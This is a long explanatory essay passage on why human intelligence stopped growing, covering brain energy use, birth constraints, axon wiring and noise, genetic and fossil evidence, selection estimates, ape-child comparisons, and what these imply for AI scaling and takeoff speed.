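An adult human's brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses at least 20% of the energy the body burns at rest. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts this share of energy at about 8% for monkeys and apes and 3–4% for most other mammals. In humans, the share is 44% for a five-year-old and about 87% for a newborn.

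*Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* combined published measurements of brain energy use with neuron counts for a few rodent and primate species, including humans. All of them used about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons. At that rate, a brain with 86 billion neurons uses about 516 kilocalories a day, and doubling the number of neurons would double that. The constant rate is only an approximation. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues note that larger neurons within a brain are now known to receive more energy than smaller ones, and that nobody has established how neurons' energy budgets compare across species.

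In 1995, the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that humans evolved larger brains and smaller guts together. Guts also use a lot of energy, so smaller ones would have freed energy for the brain. Aiello and Wheeler based this "expensive-tissue hypothesis" on a comparison of humans with several other primates.

Later tests have given mixed results. A study across many mammals found that species with relatively large brains do not have smaller guts, but *Within species support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* reports that female pipefish with larger brains store less fat around their organs. The pipefish result supports the general idea that brains compete with other uses of energy, but not the specific claim about guts. Such trade-offs are hard to test because an animal could meet the energy needs of a larger brain in many ways at once. *Reconsidering the evolution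 of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* describes a link between brain size and mating habits that changed once researchers accounted for how the animals foraged.

Another approach is to estimate how long an animal would have to spend eating, as Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012) did for primates that live on raw food in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*. Larger primates take in more calories per hour, but their intake grows only with about the square root of body weight, more slowly than their needs. Gorillas, which weigh up to three times as much as people, already feed for about eight hours a day and sometimes as long as ten, which is the maximum in the model.

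| Hours of feeding a day | Most neurons a primate could afford | Body weight at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 billion | 8 kg |
| 8 | 53 billion | 24 kg |
| 10 | 113 billion | 64 kg |

Their formulas also show how much more food a bigger human brain would have required. A 70-kilogram primate gets about 237 kilocalories from an hour of feeding. Its body needs about 1,694 kilocalories a day at rest, and a human brain brings the total to 2,210, which takes 9.3 hours of eating. A brain with twice as many neurons raises the total to 2,726 kilocalories, which takes 11.5 hours. On this model, an animal that ate like an ape could not have supported a brain that size.

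The model's agreement with observed feeding times is partly circular. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel assumed, without measuring intake, that each species eats just what a body of its weight needs, and divided this amount by the hours the species is known to spend feeding. They then used the resulting formula to predict feeding hours, and reported that the predictions matched observations for baboons, chimpanzees and orangutans. For gorillas the model predicts 8.8 hours, an hour more than the reported average.

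Diet is another weak point. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* objects that the formula is based on primates that mostly eat plants and fruit, and leaves out the meat and fat that early humans probably added. Herculano-Houzel thinks that cooking met the larger brain's energy needs, because cooked food yields far more energy in much less time. National Geographic noted in a report on the feeding study that the study can't show whether cooking or meat made the difference.

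In explaining the human plateau, when cooking began matters more than what people ate. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* dates the first cooking to about 1.5 million years ago, long before *Homo sapiens*. If that date is roughly right, our species never had to live within the limit that raw food sets on brain size. A forager with fire could have fed a larger brain, but would have had to find 516 more kilocalories every day, including in bad seasons, on top of a resting need of about 2,200. That is a lot of extra food for a brain that might not have helped the forager raise more children.

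About 140 grams of dry rice provides 516 kilocalories, so people in rich countries could easily afford to feed a second brain. Energy may help to explain why larger brains did not evolve, but it no longer prevents people from having them. People still lack larger brains because nobody knows how to grow one and evolution is too slow to have responded to cheap food.

### Birth

A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. According to an old idea called the obstetrical dilemma, upright walking favoured a narrow pelvis but large-brained babies needed a wide one, so humans evolved to give birth early, while babies' heads were still small enough to fit.

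Holly Dunsworth and colleagues proposed a different explanation in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* (2012). Late in pregnancy, a woman uses about twice her normal resting energy, which is close to the most that people can sustain for months. Birth comes at about the point when the growing fetus would need more energy than she can supply. On this account, a wider pelvis would not have made pregnancies much longer, because the mother's metabolism would still have limited them.

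Both explanations concern the brain at birth, but most human brain growth happens afterwards. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the size and structure of the human brain mainly to fast fetal growth that continues into early infancy. Evolution could have made adult brains larger still by extending this growth, without changing the size of the newborn's head. Children would then have needed more food and depended on their parents for longer. Surgeons can also now deliver a baby whose head is too large for the birth canal. Birth therefore made larger brains harder to evolve, but it doesn't set a firm limit on adult brain size.

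### Wiring and noise

Even if food and birth did not limit brain size, the parts of a larger brain would still have to communicate with each other. The science writer Douglas Fox surveyed research on this problem in *The Limits of Intelligence*, published in Scientific American.

Neurons send signals along thin fibres called axons. In a larger brain the axons have to be longer, so signals take more time to arrive. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian told Fox that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes its signals only about 40% faster. If a brain became twice as wide, its signals would have to travel twice as fast to cross it in the same time. The axons' width would have to double twice, since 1.4 times 1.4 is about 2. Each axon would then be four times as thick and twice as long, so it would use about eight times as much energy.

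Space is also a problem, because if the bundle of axons that joins the two halves of the brain kept up with brain growth in both number of connections and speed, it would become so thick that it pushed the halves apart and cancelled the benefit. Real brains instead have longer delays and fewer long connections, and neurons that do similar work form clusters with mostly local connections. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi thinks this explains why larger brains have more specialised areas, which researchers had long taken as a sign of intelligence.

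Larger primate brains seem to lose speed and connectivity gradually. *In the Light of Evolution* reports measurements suggesting that when the number of neurons in a primate's cortex doubles, the share with long-distance axons falls by about 10% and those axons become about 18% longer. Their thickness hardly changes, so signals would take roughly 18% longer to arrive. If this trend continued above human size, a doubled cortex would be somewhat slower and less connected, but it would still have twice as many neurons. These measurements give no evidence that brains stop working just above human size.

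Slightly worse connections could still matter a lot. Fox describes brain-scanning studies in which people with more direct links between brain areas tended to have higher IQs or better working memory. One of these studies had only 29 participants, and the correlations can't show that more direct links caused the higher scores.

Random noise limits how far evolution could have shrunk neurons to pack in more of them. Neurons produce their signals with ion channels, protein valves that let charged particles through the cell membrane. Heat can randomly flip a valve open or shut. This hardly matters in a large neuron, where many valves have to open together to send a signal, but in a very thin axon, a single valve that opens by accident can set off a false signal. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his collaborators calculated that axons become unusable at a width of about 150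 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than a hundred. Stiffer valves would flip by accident less often, but they would take more energy to open.

Of the constraints here, noise comes closest to a true barrier, but it limits how thin axons can be rather than intelligence as a whole. Laughlin doubts that brains have a hard limit like the speed of light. He expects each addition to the brain to help less than the one before.

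### Ten bits a second

Human behaviour is also slow in a way that has little to do with the speed of single neurons. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that it runs at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no choice. A fast typist presses about ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. They estimated that the senses take in about a billion bits a second.

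If the estimate of 10 bits a second is right, the number of neurons doesn't seem to be what makes people slow. The brain's 86 billion neurons have plenty of capacity to handle more than that, yet people can follow only one train of thought at a time. Adding neurons might not change this, though organising them differently might.

One objection is that the result depends on what we count. While typing, a person also keeps their balance, moves their eyes and adjusts the force of every finger. The typing calculation leaves out these actions, and including them would give a much higher figure.

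The estimate also measures how fast people make choices, not how much thinking goes into each one. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 32 possible moves produces only five bits, however good the move or intelligent the player. The figure is therefore better evidence about how quickly people can act and communicate than about how intelligent a mind can be.

### Which limits would apply to a machine

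Brain size in our ancestors was limited by their need to find food every day and to carry and give birth to their young. A machine needs electricity, which may be expensive, but its developers can buy far more than the roughly 25 watts a human brain uses.

Noisy ion channels and slow axons are limits of neurons as a material. Evolution couldn't replace neurons with something better, because it can only modify what an animal already has. The neurobiologist Heinrich Reichert compared this in Scientific American to building a battleship from modified aeroplane parts. The brains of honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals look very different, but according to the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth, their circuits for vision, smell and navigation have the same basic arrangement. Fox takes this as a sign that little room for improvement may be left. That may be true of circuits made from neurons, but engineers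 can use other materials and designs.

Physics limits machines too. No signal can travel faster than light, and any device that becomes small enough has to use more energy or tolerate more errors. Chip makers already face a version of Laughlin's problem, since a transistor can become so small that one stray atom changes how it behaves. But these limits are far beyond the ones that brains meet. For example, light is about 2.5 million times as fast as the fastest nerve signal.

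As any system grows, it has to connect parts that are further apart. A very large AI might therefore have to give up some long-distance connections and divide its work among separate clusters, as large brains do. If this is one reason brains get diminishing returns from size, machines will eventually have the same problem, but their faster signals should let them grow much larger first.

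## Genetic and fossil evidence on whether humans could have become smarter

Genes and fossils give more direct evidence than brain measurements, which can't settle whether our ancestors could have become much cleverer. Differences between living people suggest how much improvement was possible without a new kind of brain, and fossil skulls show how fast brains grew and when the growth stopped.

### Brain volume and test scores

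All healthy human brains have nearly the same structure, yet people differ a lot in ability. Psychologists usually measure ability with intelligence tests and scale the scores so that the average IQ is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, is 15. About two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average, between 85 and 115.

People with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests. Researchers measure this link with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if two measurements have no straight-line relationship and 1 if they rise together in a perfect straight line. The first study to use brain scans reported 0.51 in 1991, but it had only 40 participants, and estimates fell as samples grew. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined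 194 independent samples with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24, the same as in Pietschnig's 2015 meta-analysis.

They also repeated the calculation with many different ways of choosing and combining studies. Most reasonable choices gave a correlation in the mid-0.20s, and the most extreme gave 0.10 and 0.37. Even the middle figures may be slightly too high, because researchers are more likely to report strong results than weak ones. But poor tests can make a real correlation look weaker. Among healthy people, studies with excellent intelligence tests gave 0.31, while those with good tests gave 0.19.

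Nave, Jung and colleagues (2018) avoided selective reporting in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* by publishing their analysis plan in advance. They used brain scans of 13,608 British adults and found a correlation of 0.19 between brain size and test scores after adjusting for age, sex, height and ancestry. The test had only 13 questions and a two-minute limit, so scores varied a lot by chance. Correcting for this raised the correlation to as much as 0.25.

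At a correlation of 0.2, brain volume accounts for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the variance in test scores. One standard deviation of brain volume is about 10%, so we would expect somebody with a brain 10% larger than average to score 0.2 standard deviations above average, or an IQ of about 103. This prediction is very weak, because among people whose brains all had the same volume, the standard deviation of IQ would still be about 14.7 instead of 15.

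The link could arise without larger brains making anybody cleverer. For example, some families may provide both better food, which helps brains grow, and better schooling. Comparing siblings removes many such differences between families. *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families* found no link within 36 pairs of siblings, but a sample that small would usually miss a true correlation of 0.2. Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019) noted in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* that the earlier sibling studies had all had fewer than 100 participants. With more data, they found that the sibling with the larger brain tended to have the higher IQ.

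In a review of genetic research on intelligence, Lee and Morris (2025) explain another test of whether a larger brain raises intelligence. If it does, any gene variant that enlarges the brain should also raise test scores. But a variant that raises test scores need not enlarge the brain, because it could raise intelligence in some other way, such as by adjusting the connections between neurons. One study found 24 places in the genome with a clear effect on brain volume, and all 24 affected IQ in the same direction. Of 243 places with a clear effect on IQ, only 151, or 62%, affected brain volume in the same direction.

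The first of these patterns became weaker when larger studies added more variants. Lee and Morris conclude that the link is probably causal, but that volume may stand in for something else, such as the number of neurons in important regions. Sex differences also suggest that volume isn't what matters most. Men have larger brains than women on average, but *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports little or no difference in average intelligence.

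A naive extrapolation from these figures predicts that doubling brain size would add 30 IQ points, since a 100% increase is ten standard deviations, each worth 3 points. The average person would then have an IQ of 130, a level that about one person in 44 already reaches. If this were right, brain size would be a poor explanation of the human plateau, because even a doubled brain would leave people well within the human range, from the weakest human performance to the best.

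However, no healthy person has a brain near that size, so the calculation goes far beyond the data. Nave and colleagues found that the link seemed to weaken or disappear among people with unusually large or small brains. The true effect of doubling could also be much larger than 30 points. A human brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, and the gap in what the two species can learn looks far greater than any gap between healthy people. Differences in volume within one species may be too small, and too mixed up with other factors, for us to predict what a large change would do.

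### How much improvement existing genes allow

Thousands of places in the genome affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. A child randomly inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene, so comparisons within families work much like an experiment. Lee and Morris describe a study that predicted people's IQs by adding up the effects of their gene variants. When the researchers took the parents' genes into account, about 80% of the prediction's apparent effect remained, so most of that effect reflected genes that actually influence IQ.

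The physicist Stephen Hsu argued in *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming* (2014) that combining the best existing variants in one person could produce somebody about 100 standard deviations above average. To see where such a number comes from, suppose 10,000 variants matter equally and each person has an even chance of carrying the better version of each. People would then have 5,000 of the better versions on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Somebody with all 10,000 would be 5,000 above average, or 100 standard deviations. By luck alone, the best of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would be only six or seven standard deviations above average.

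We shouldn't take the 100 literally, because the model assumes that the effects of variants keep adding up however many a person has, and nobody has tested that anywhere near this extreme. Two variants that each help a little might do nothing extra together, or might do harm. An IQ of 1,600 also has no clear meaning, since the tests only rank people against each other. But even a small part of this increase would produce people cleverer than anyone in history. Animal breeders have moved other traits far outside their original range in a similar way. Modern meat chickens grow several times as heavy as chickens of the same age did in the 1950s, though many have weak legs and hearts.

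In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much choosing among embryos could raise a child's IQ. They assumed that genetic potential for IQ varies among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos would then be 11.5 points above the couple's average, and the best of a hundred 18.8 points, so testing ten times as many embryos adds only about 7 points. Selecting over several generations would achieve much more, because each generation combines good variants from different families. These estimates assume that doctors can accurately predict an embryo's genetic potential, which they can't do at present.

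Both calculations suggest that people could become smarter without a larger skull, faster neurons or any new gene. This is evidence against the hardware explanation in its strict sense, but it fits the broad sense better, because the better variants were already spread across the population and nobody could identify or combine them.

### Better copies and better designs

Differences in intelligence between people may be weak evidence of how hard it is to design a better mind. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, examined the argument that because the slowest and cleverest people have almost identical brains, engineers who can build an AI as capable as the slowest person will soon build one as capable as Einstein. She called this reasoning wrong because the cleverest people might have better copies of the same design rather than a better design.

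She compared people to rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds. If one of them crawls because its fuel tank is broken, an afternoon's work may be enough to make it fast, because almost all the design work is already done. Somebody building a first car from nothing starts with hardly any of that design work, and might need two centuries to get from a crawl to the same speed.

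Harmful mutations could cause some of the differences in people's intelligence. Children are born with new mutations, most of which do nothing, but some slightly damage the brain. Natural selection removes the harmful ones over many generations while new ones keep arising, so the population settles at a level where the two balance. We would then see a wide range of ability however hard it was to improve on the basic human design, so we couldn't use the range to judge how hard that was.

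Grace didn't claim to know how much of the variation comes from harmful mutations, but thought the possibility too likely to ignore. If they account for a large share, Hsu's extrapolation describes something like a human brain with no harmful mutations. That brain might be far better than any that has ever existed, because everybody carries many such mutations, but the extrapolation wouldn't show what a different design could do. Mutations could also partly explain the plateau. Selection for intelligence might have continued throughout human history and only kept people from becoming less intelligent.

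### Why selection might have left improvements unused

Intelligence may also have drawbacks that stopped evolution from increasing it. The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued this in a 2011 paper, which the Association for Psychological Science summarises in *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* They compare intelligence with height. Being eight feet tall might be useful, but most hearts couldn't pump blood that high. Similarly, a larger brain would make birth more dangerous.

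They also find trade-offs within thinking. Ritalin and amphetamines often help only people who have trouble paying attention, and can make others perform worse. Hills suggests that too much focus is harmful in a task such as driving, where what needs attention keeps changing. A very vivid memory can also be a burden, as it is for people with post-traumatic stress disorder who can't stop remembering a terrible event. He concludes that a "supermind" that is better at everything is unlikely ever to exist.

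These examples show that a brain can have too much of one quality, but they don't show that people couldn't be better all round. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which wouldn't happen if mental abilities mostly competed with each other. Lee and Morris describe a study that found 27 places in the genome where a variant affected scores on every test in the same direction. Constraints the tests don't measure, such as food, birth and health, therefore seem more likely to have held intelligence back than competition between mental abilities. Memory doesn't have to be a burden for a machine either, since it could keep a complete record and consult it only when needed.

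Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg suggested a general way to examine such costs in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). For any proposed improvement to people, they ask why evolution hasn't already made it. They describe three kinds of good answer:

- **Conditions have changed.** An improvement that cost too much for our ancestors may be affordable now. A brain that needs more food is an example.
- **Evolution was selecting for something else.** Selection favours traits that leave more surviving descendants. People may want to be good at physics, but for most of human history this would have helped nobody raise children.
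- **Evolution couldn't get there.** Selection works by small changes, each of which has to be useful or at least harmless when it appears. It can't make a design worse for a thousand generations in order to reach a better one.

Only the third answer describes a true barrier, and it applies to evolution's way of searching, not to engineers, who can abandon a design and start again. The other two answers imply that smarter humans were possible, but that greater intelligence would not have given our ancestors more descendants. If we can't find a good answer for a proposed improvement, Bostrom and Sandberg think we should suspect that it has a hidden drawback.

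### Two million years of skulls

A skull shows roughly how large a brain was, but not how its cells were connected. The figures below are rounded averages, and individuals in every group varied widely.

| Group | When they lived | Typical brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3 to 4 million years ago | 450 cm³ |
| Early *Homo* | about 2 million years ago | 600 cm³ |
| *Homo erectus* | from about 1.9 million years ago | 950 cm³ |
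| Neanderthals | until about 40,000 years ago | 1,450 cm³ |
| Living people | today | 1,350 cm³ |

Brain volume more than doubled over two million years. *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families* points out that this growth happened despite what look like severe disadvantages, so larger brains must have brought some compensating benefit. Greater intelligence is an obvious candidate, but the paper tested this idea in a small study and the results did not support it.

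The growth then levelled off, with brains already in today's range about 300,000 years ago. We would expect this if the benefits of a larger brain had stopped outweighing its drawbacks, or if our ancestors had reached a physical limit. We can't tell from brain volume alone which explanation is right, or rule out further improvement of another kind, perhaps connected with the later change in brain shape.

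Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours. Their ancestors separated from ours more than 400,000 years ago, although the two groups later interbred. Both lineages had smaller-brained ancestors and ended up with brains of about the same size. This suggests that something common to both groups stopped the growth, such as the energy a large brain uses or the difficulty of giving birth to a large-headed child. Neanderthals were also more heavily built, and part of their brains may have served their larger bodies. They left no sign of farming, writing or cities in several hundred thousand years, but neither did our own ancestors for most of that time, so we can't infer that Neanderthals were less intelligent.

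Some researchers think human brains have shrunk recently. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues (2021) looked for changes in the trend in skull volume and found a decrease starting about 3,000 years ago. They suggested, partly by analogy with ants, that people who could rely on a large group's knowledge no longer needed such large brains. In *Did the Transition to Complex Societies in the Holocene Drive a Reduction in Brain Size?*, Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski (2022) objected that more than half of those skulls came from roughly the last century, leaving few to show what happened 3,000 years ago. They found no such decrease in their own analysis.

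Even if brains did shrink by 100 cm³, the effect on intelligence may have been too small to notice. In the data that Nave and colleagues analysed, an extra 100 cm³ of brain volume was associated with test scores 0.14 standard deviations higher, or about 2 IQ points.

### What ancient DNA adds

Researchers can also look for selection directly, by comparing DNA from ancient skeletons with DNA from people alive today. Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues did this in a 2024 preprint, *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA to elucidate human adaptation*. They used DNA from 8,433 people from Europe and western Asia who had lived over the past 14,000 years, and from 6,510 modern people. They looked for variants that had become steadily more or less common over time, beyond what migration and chance would explain, and identified 347 places in the genome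 where selection had very probably acted.

Genetic variants that are associated today with higher intelligence test scores, household income and years of schooling became more common. Selection on variants that affect thinking therefore doesn't seem to have stopped when brains reached their present size.

However, Akbari and colleagues warn that these traits were measured in modern industrial societies, and that we don't know which traits were useful in the past. Nobody went to school 8,000 years ago, so a variant now associated with more schooling might have spread because it improved health or made people more willing to plan ahead. Genetic scores based on living people may also be less accurate for people who lived thousands of years ago in very different conditions. The study also covers only one region and less than 5% of the time since our species appeared, so it can't show what happened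 during the rest of that time.

### What weak selection could have achieved

We can estimate how much intelligence might have risen under steady selection. Animal breeders use a simple formula for this, called the breeder's equation:

*R = h²S*

*S*, the strength of selection, is how far the parents of the next generation are above the average of their own generation, giving more weight to parents with more children. *h²*, the heritability, is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic effects that children reliably inherit. *R* is the resulting rise in the average from one generation to the next.

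Suppose intelligence has a heritability of 0.5, and parents are on average 0.02 standard deviations, or 0.3 IQ points, above their generation's mean. Each generation would then be 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 standard deviations smarter than the last. Nobody would notice this, even over a lifetime, but it would add up to one standard deviation in 100 generations, or about 2,700 years, and to 100 standard deviations in 10,000 generations, which is roughly how long *Homo sapiens* has existed.

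No such increase happened, so either selection for intelligence was far weaker than this on average, or something opposed it, such as the costs of a larger brain or the steady arrival of harmful mutations. A shortage of time can't explain the plateau on its own, because even very weak selection would have had time to produce large effects.

The human brain grew at about a hundredth of the rate in the example, even during what we usually think of as a period of rapid brain growth. Going from 600 to 1,350 cm³ takes between eight and nine steps of 10%, or eight to nine standard deviations. This took two million years, or about 74,000 generations of 27 years, so the average change was about 0.0001 standard deviations per generation. There may have been short bursts of much stronger selection, but long periods without growth, or with shrinkage, must have largely cancelled them out.

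The breeder's equation works best over a few generations, and stretching it to 10,000 breaks several of its assumptions:

- **Heritability doesn't stay the same.** As the better variants become universal, there is less variation left to select. By the simple model behind Hsu's figure, a rise of 100 standard deviations would use up all of it, and further progress would have to wait for new mutations.
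- **Some selection has no lasting effect.** If well-fed children grow up both cleverer and more likely to have families, parents will be cleverer than average, but their children won't inherit the good meals.
- **Traits are connected.** A variant that raises intelligence may also affect health or fertility, and selection acts on all its effects together.
- **Conditions change.** A trait that helps in one climate or society may be a disadvantage a thousand years later.

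We also can't measure the intelligence of people who lived 300,000 years ago. Average intelligence could have risen by two or three standard deviations since then without leaving any trace in skull size. But we can rule out a sustained rise at anything like the rate in the example.

### From apes to humans

Some people also cite the fossil record as a reason to expect AI to improve very suddenly. According to *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the argument is that human ancestors split from those of chimpanzees only a few million years ago, and humans then became much more capable far faster than earlier evolution would suggest. Perhaps AI will also reach a point where a small further change makes it far more capable. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes this as one of the main arguments that Yudkowsky and others give for a fast takeoff.

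If small changes to an ape's brain can make such a difference to its intelligence, a few more might make a similar difference. This would make it harder to explain why human intelligence plateaued, because evolution could easily have improved it further.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave an influential reply in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length. His argument goes like this:

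1. Natural selection favoured chimpanzees that were good at living as chimpanzees. It was hardly selecting them for technology, science or passing on knowledge.
2. There may therefore have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things, but which evolution had no reason to make.
3. What selection favours can change quickly. When these abilities began to matter for our ancestors' survival, evolution improved them quickly.
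4. AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful all along, so they are less likely to leave simple and valuable changes unmade until the end.

Christiano adds that human intelligence helps groups more than individuals. Someone who teaches their whole band a useful skill gains little more from it than the others do. Selection acts mainly on individuals, so it may have been slow to favour abilities that mainly benefited other people.

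AI Impacts similarly argues that humans are obviously far better than other apes at building cities and flying to the Moon. It is much less clear that they are far better at what evolution was selecting for, which was short-term physical and social success. AI Impacts thinks that selecting animals for human-like success from the start could have produced some with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like us but somewhat less capable.

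Christiano's argument could help explain the plateau as well as the rise before it. If intelligence rose because selection started to favour it, it could have stopped rising when that selection ended, without reaching a physical limit. This would happen if, for example, people slightly cleverer than the rest of their band raised no more children than anybody else.

Grace pointed out another consequence in a reply to a comment on her 2015 article. If there was little selection for intelligence between the first apes and us, then the difference in design between the best chimpanzee and the best human should also be fairly small, since only selection could have produced the improvements. That would be good news for anyone trying to build an AI smarter than humans, but it depends on how weak the selection was.

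### Objections to Christiano's reply

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* argues that the rapid rise of humans is still weak evidence for sudden progress in AI. It pictures possible minds as a landscape where higher ground means greater intelligence. Evolution moves across this landscape in small steps, because children differ only slightly from their parents. If intelligence shot up anyway, the ground must be very steep in places. Evolution found a cliff while selecting for something else, so AI developers who look for steep ground on purpose might find cliffs even more often.

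A comment on that essay defends Christiano by suggesting that evolution may have gone hundreds of millions of years without selecting for greater intelligence. Once that selection began, intelligence could have risen steadily, and the rise would look sudden only in comparison with the long period before it. We can't tell from the late start alone whether the rise was abrupt or gradual. This seems right to me, but it means only that human evolution is weak evidence about AI in either direction.

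*Continuing the takeoffs debate* raises a different doubt, about whether AI developers will avoid evolution's mistakes. Its author gives only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. Researchers have overlooked good ideas before. For example, the field largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. The author also suspects that people who had never seen a species with culture would not have predicted how useful learning from each other would be to chimpanzees.

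Developers also have less control over modern AI than engineers have over most machines. They choose a goal and a training method, and training then adjusts the system in ways that nobody fully understands. If they can't measure the abilities they want, they have to train for something easier to measure and hope that the abilities follow, which is roughly how evolution produced human intelligence.

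The author also put the chance at 50% that some simple change would have made chimpanzees much better at building on each other's knowledge. A reply, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, says that such changes obviously existed, because humans could hardly have evolved without them. On this view, the only real question is whether AI developers would miss similar changes.

The ape-to-human comparison also suggests that a larger brain alone might be enough to greatly increase intelligence. Human brains are about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, so perhaps tripling an AI's hardware would bring a similar leap. AI Impacts replies that if more hardware brought such large gains, developers would already be using as much of it as they could afford. Progress would jump only if much more hardware became available all at once, or if somebody discovered a method that could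 suddenly put existing hardware to use.

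## Experiments and historical records on shared knowledge

Humans differ from apes in how much they learn from each other, as well as in brain size. Nearly everything a person can do, from lighting a fire to solving an equation, was first worked out by someone else. The main alternative to the hardware explanation is that human power comes mostly from this shared knowledge, so a slightly better brain would have added little.

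Suppose somebody learns 99% of her skills from other people and invents the other 1%. If a better brain made her 50% more inventive, she would have only half a percent more skills. A brain that was better at learning from others might help her more, but she could still learn only what the people around her knew.

### Young children and apes

Very young children have human brains but have not yet learned much, so comparing them with apes may show what the brain alone provides. To decide between two hypotheses, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. If people simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should do better at everything. If people instead evolved special skills for learning from others, and get most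 of their other abilities through those skills, young children should be ahead only on social tasks.

In the physical tasks, the children and apes had to track a hidden reward as it moved, choose the larger of two amounts, or work out which tool would bring a reward within reach. In the social tasks, they had to follow a person's gaze, understand what someone was trying to do, or solve a puzzle after watching a demonstration. Each child or ape spent three to five hours on the tests, spread over several days.

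| Correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding other minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The social learning test, which had only three trials, accounts for about half of the gap between children and chimpanzees on social tasks. Without it, the children would have averaged about 69% and the chimpanzees 49%.

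The chimpanzees and children had equal scores on physical tasks overall, but they differed greatly on some of them. For example, 74% of the chimpanzees used a stick to get a reward that was out of reach, compared with only 23% of the children. The children were better at three other tasks that involved cause and effect. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the special human ability may therefore be a broader ability to understand hidden causes, including other people's thoughts.

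Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that this study and others like it did not treat the two groups alike. The apes took the tests in cages and the children did not. The apes were also between 3 and 21 years old. Most importantly, the children had spent their lives with people who pointed at things and handed them over, so they had practised for the social tasks. In another study of pointing, the apes did worse than children on average, but the only two raised by people did about as well as the children. Herrmann and colleagues checked whether shyness explained their results and found that bolder apes did no better on the social tasks, but this check doesn't address the difference in upbringing.

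The tests may also be too crude to detect the benefits of a larger brain. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons performed largely comparably to apes on the tests. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens on a similar set of tests, although their brains weigh only about 15 grams. If animals with brains of such different sizes get similar scores, equal scores for chimpanzees and children are weak evidence that a larger brain doesn't help with physical problems.

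The large gap in social learning fits better with evidence from outside the laboratory. For example, *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* reports little evidence that apes explicitly teach their young. But the ability to learn from others is a feature of the brain, so the gap doesn't show that brains matter less than culture.

Chollet goes further, citing reports that children who grow up without human contact never develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky, replying for MIRI, compares this with vision. The visual cortex doesn't develop properly in a child who sees nothing, but this doesn't mean that the brain contributes little to seeing. Children reliably had light as humans evolved, so the brain evolved to need light to develop. They also reliably had company, so the brain could have evolved to need that too.

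### Groups of players

Experiments on groups can test whether sharing lets people achieve more than any of them could alone. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) had students play a computer game in which they built a totem pole. Players began with six materials and combined up to four at a time to discover new items, which they could combine further. They needed at least eight discoveries before they could produce the first log for the pole. Players in groups could look up each other's discoveries and how to make them. Everyone had 45 minutes.

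Only 18% of people playing alone built a totem, compared with 70% in groups of three and 87% in groups of six. The average scores were 181, 774 and 1,461.

Some of this difference would arise even if groups never combined their ideas, because one member's success can spread to the rest. If each player had an 18% chance of success, at least one of three independent players would succeed 45% of the time, and at least one of six 70% of the time. Groups of both sizes did better. In the groups of six, 70% of players scored at least as high as the best of the 60 people who played alone, so groups were building on discoveries as well as spreading them.

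Derex and Boyd also ran the game with bots that combined items at random. People playing alone scored almost four times as much as lone bots, but people in groups of six scored 15 times as much as bots in groups of six. Reasoning therefore helped more when players could share what they found. This counts against the idea that better brains add little in a species with culture, at least for the group as a whole. However, the difference between a person and a random bot is far larger than any that natural selection could have produced in a few generations.

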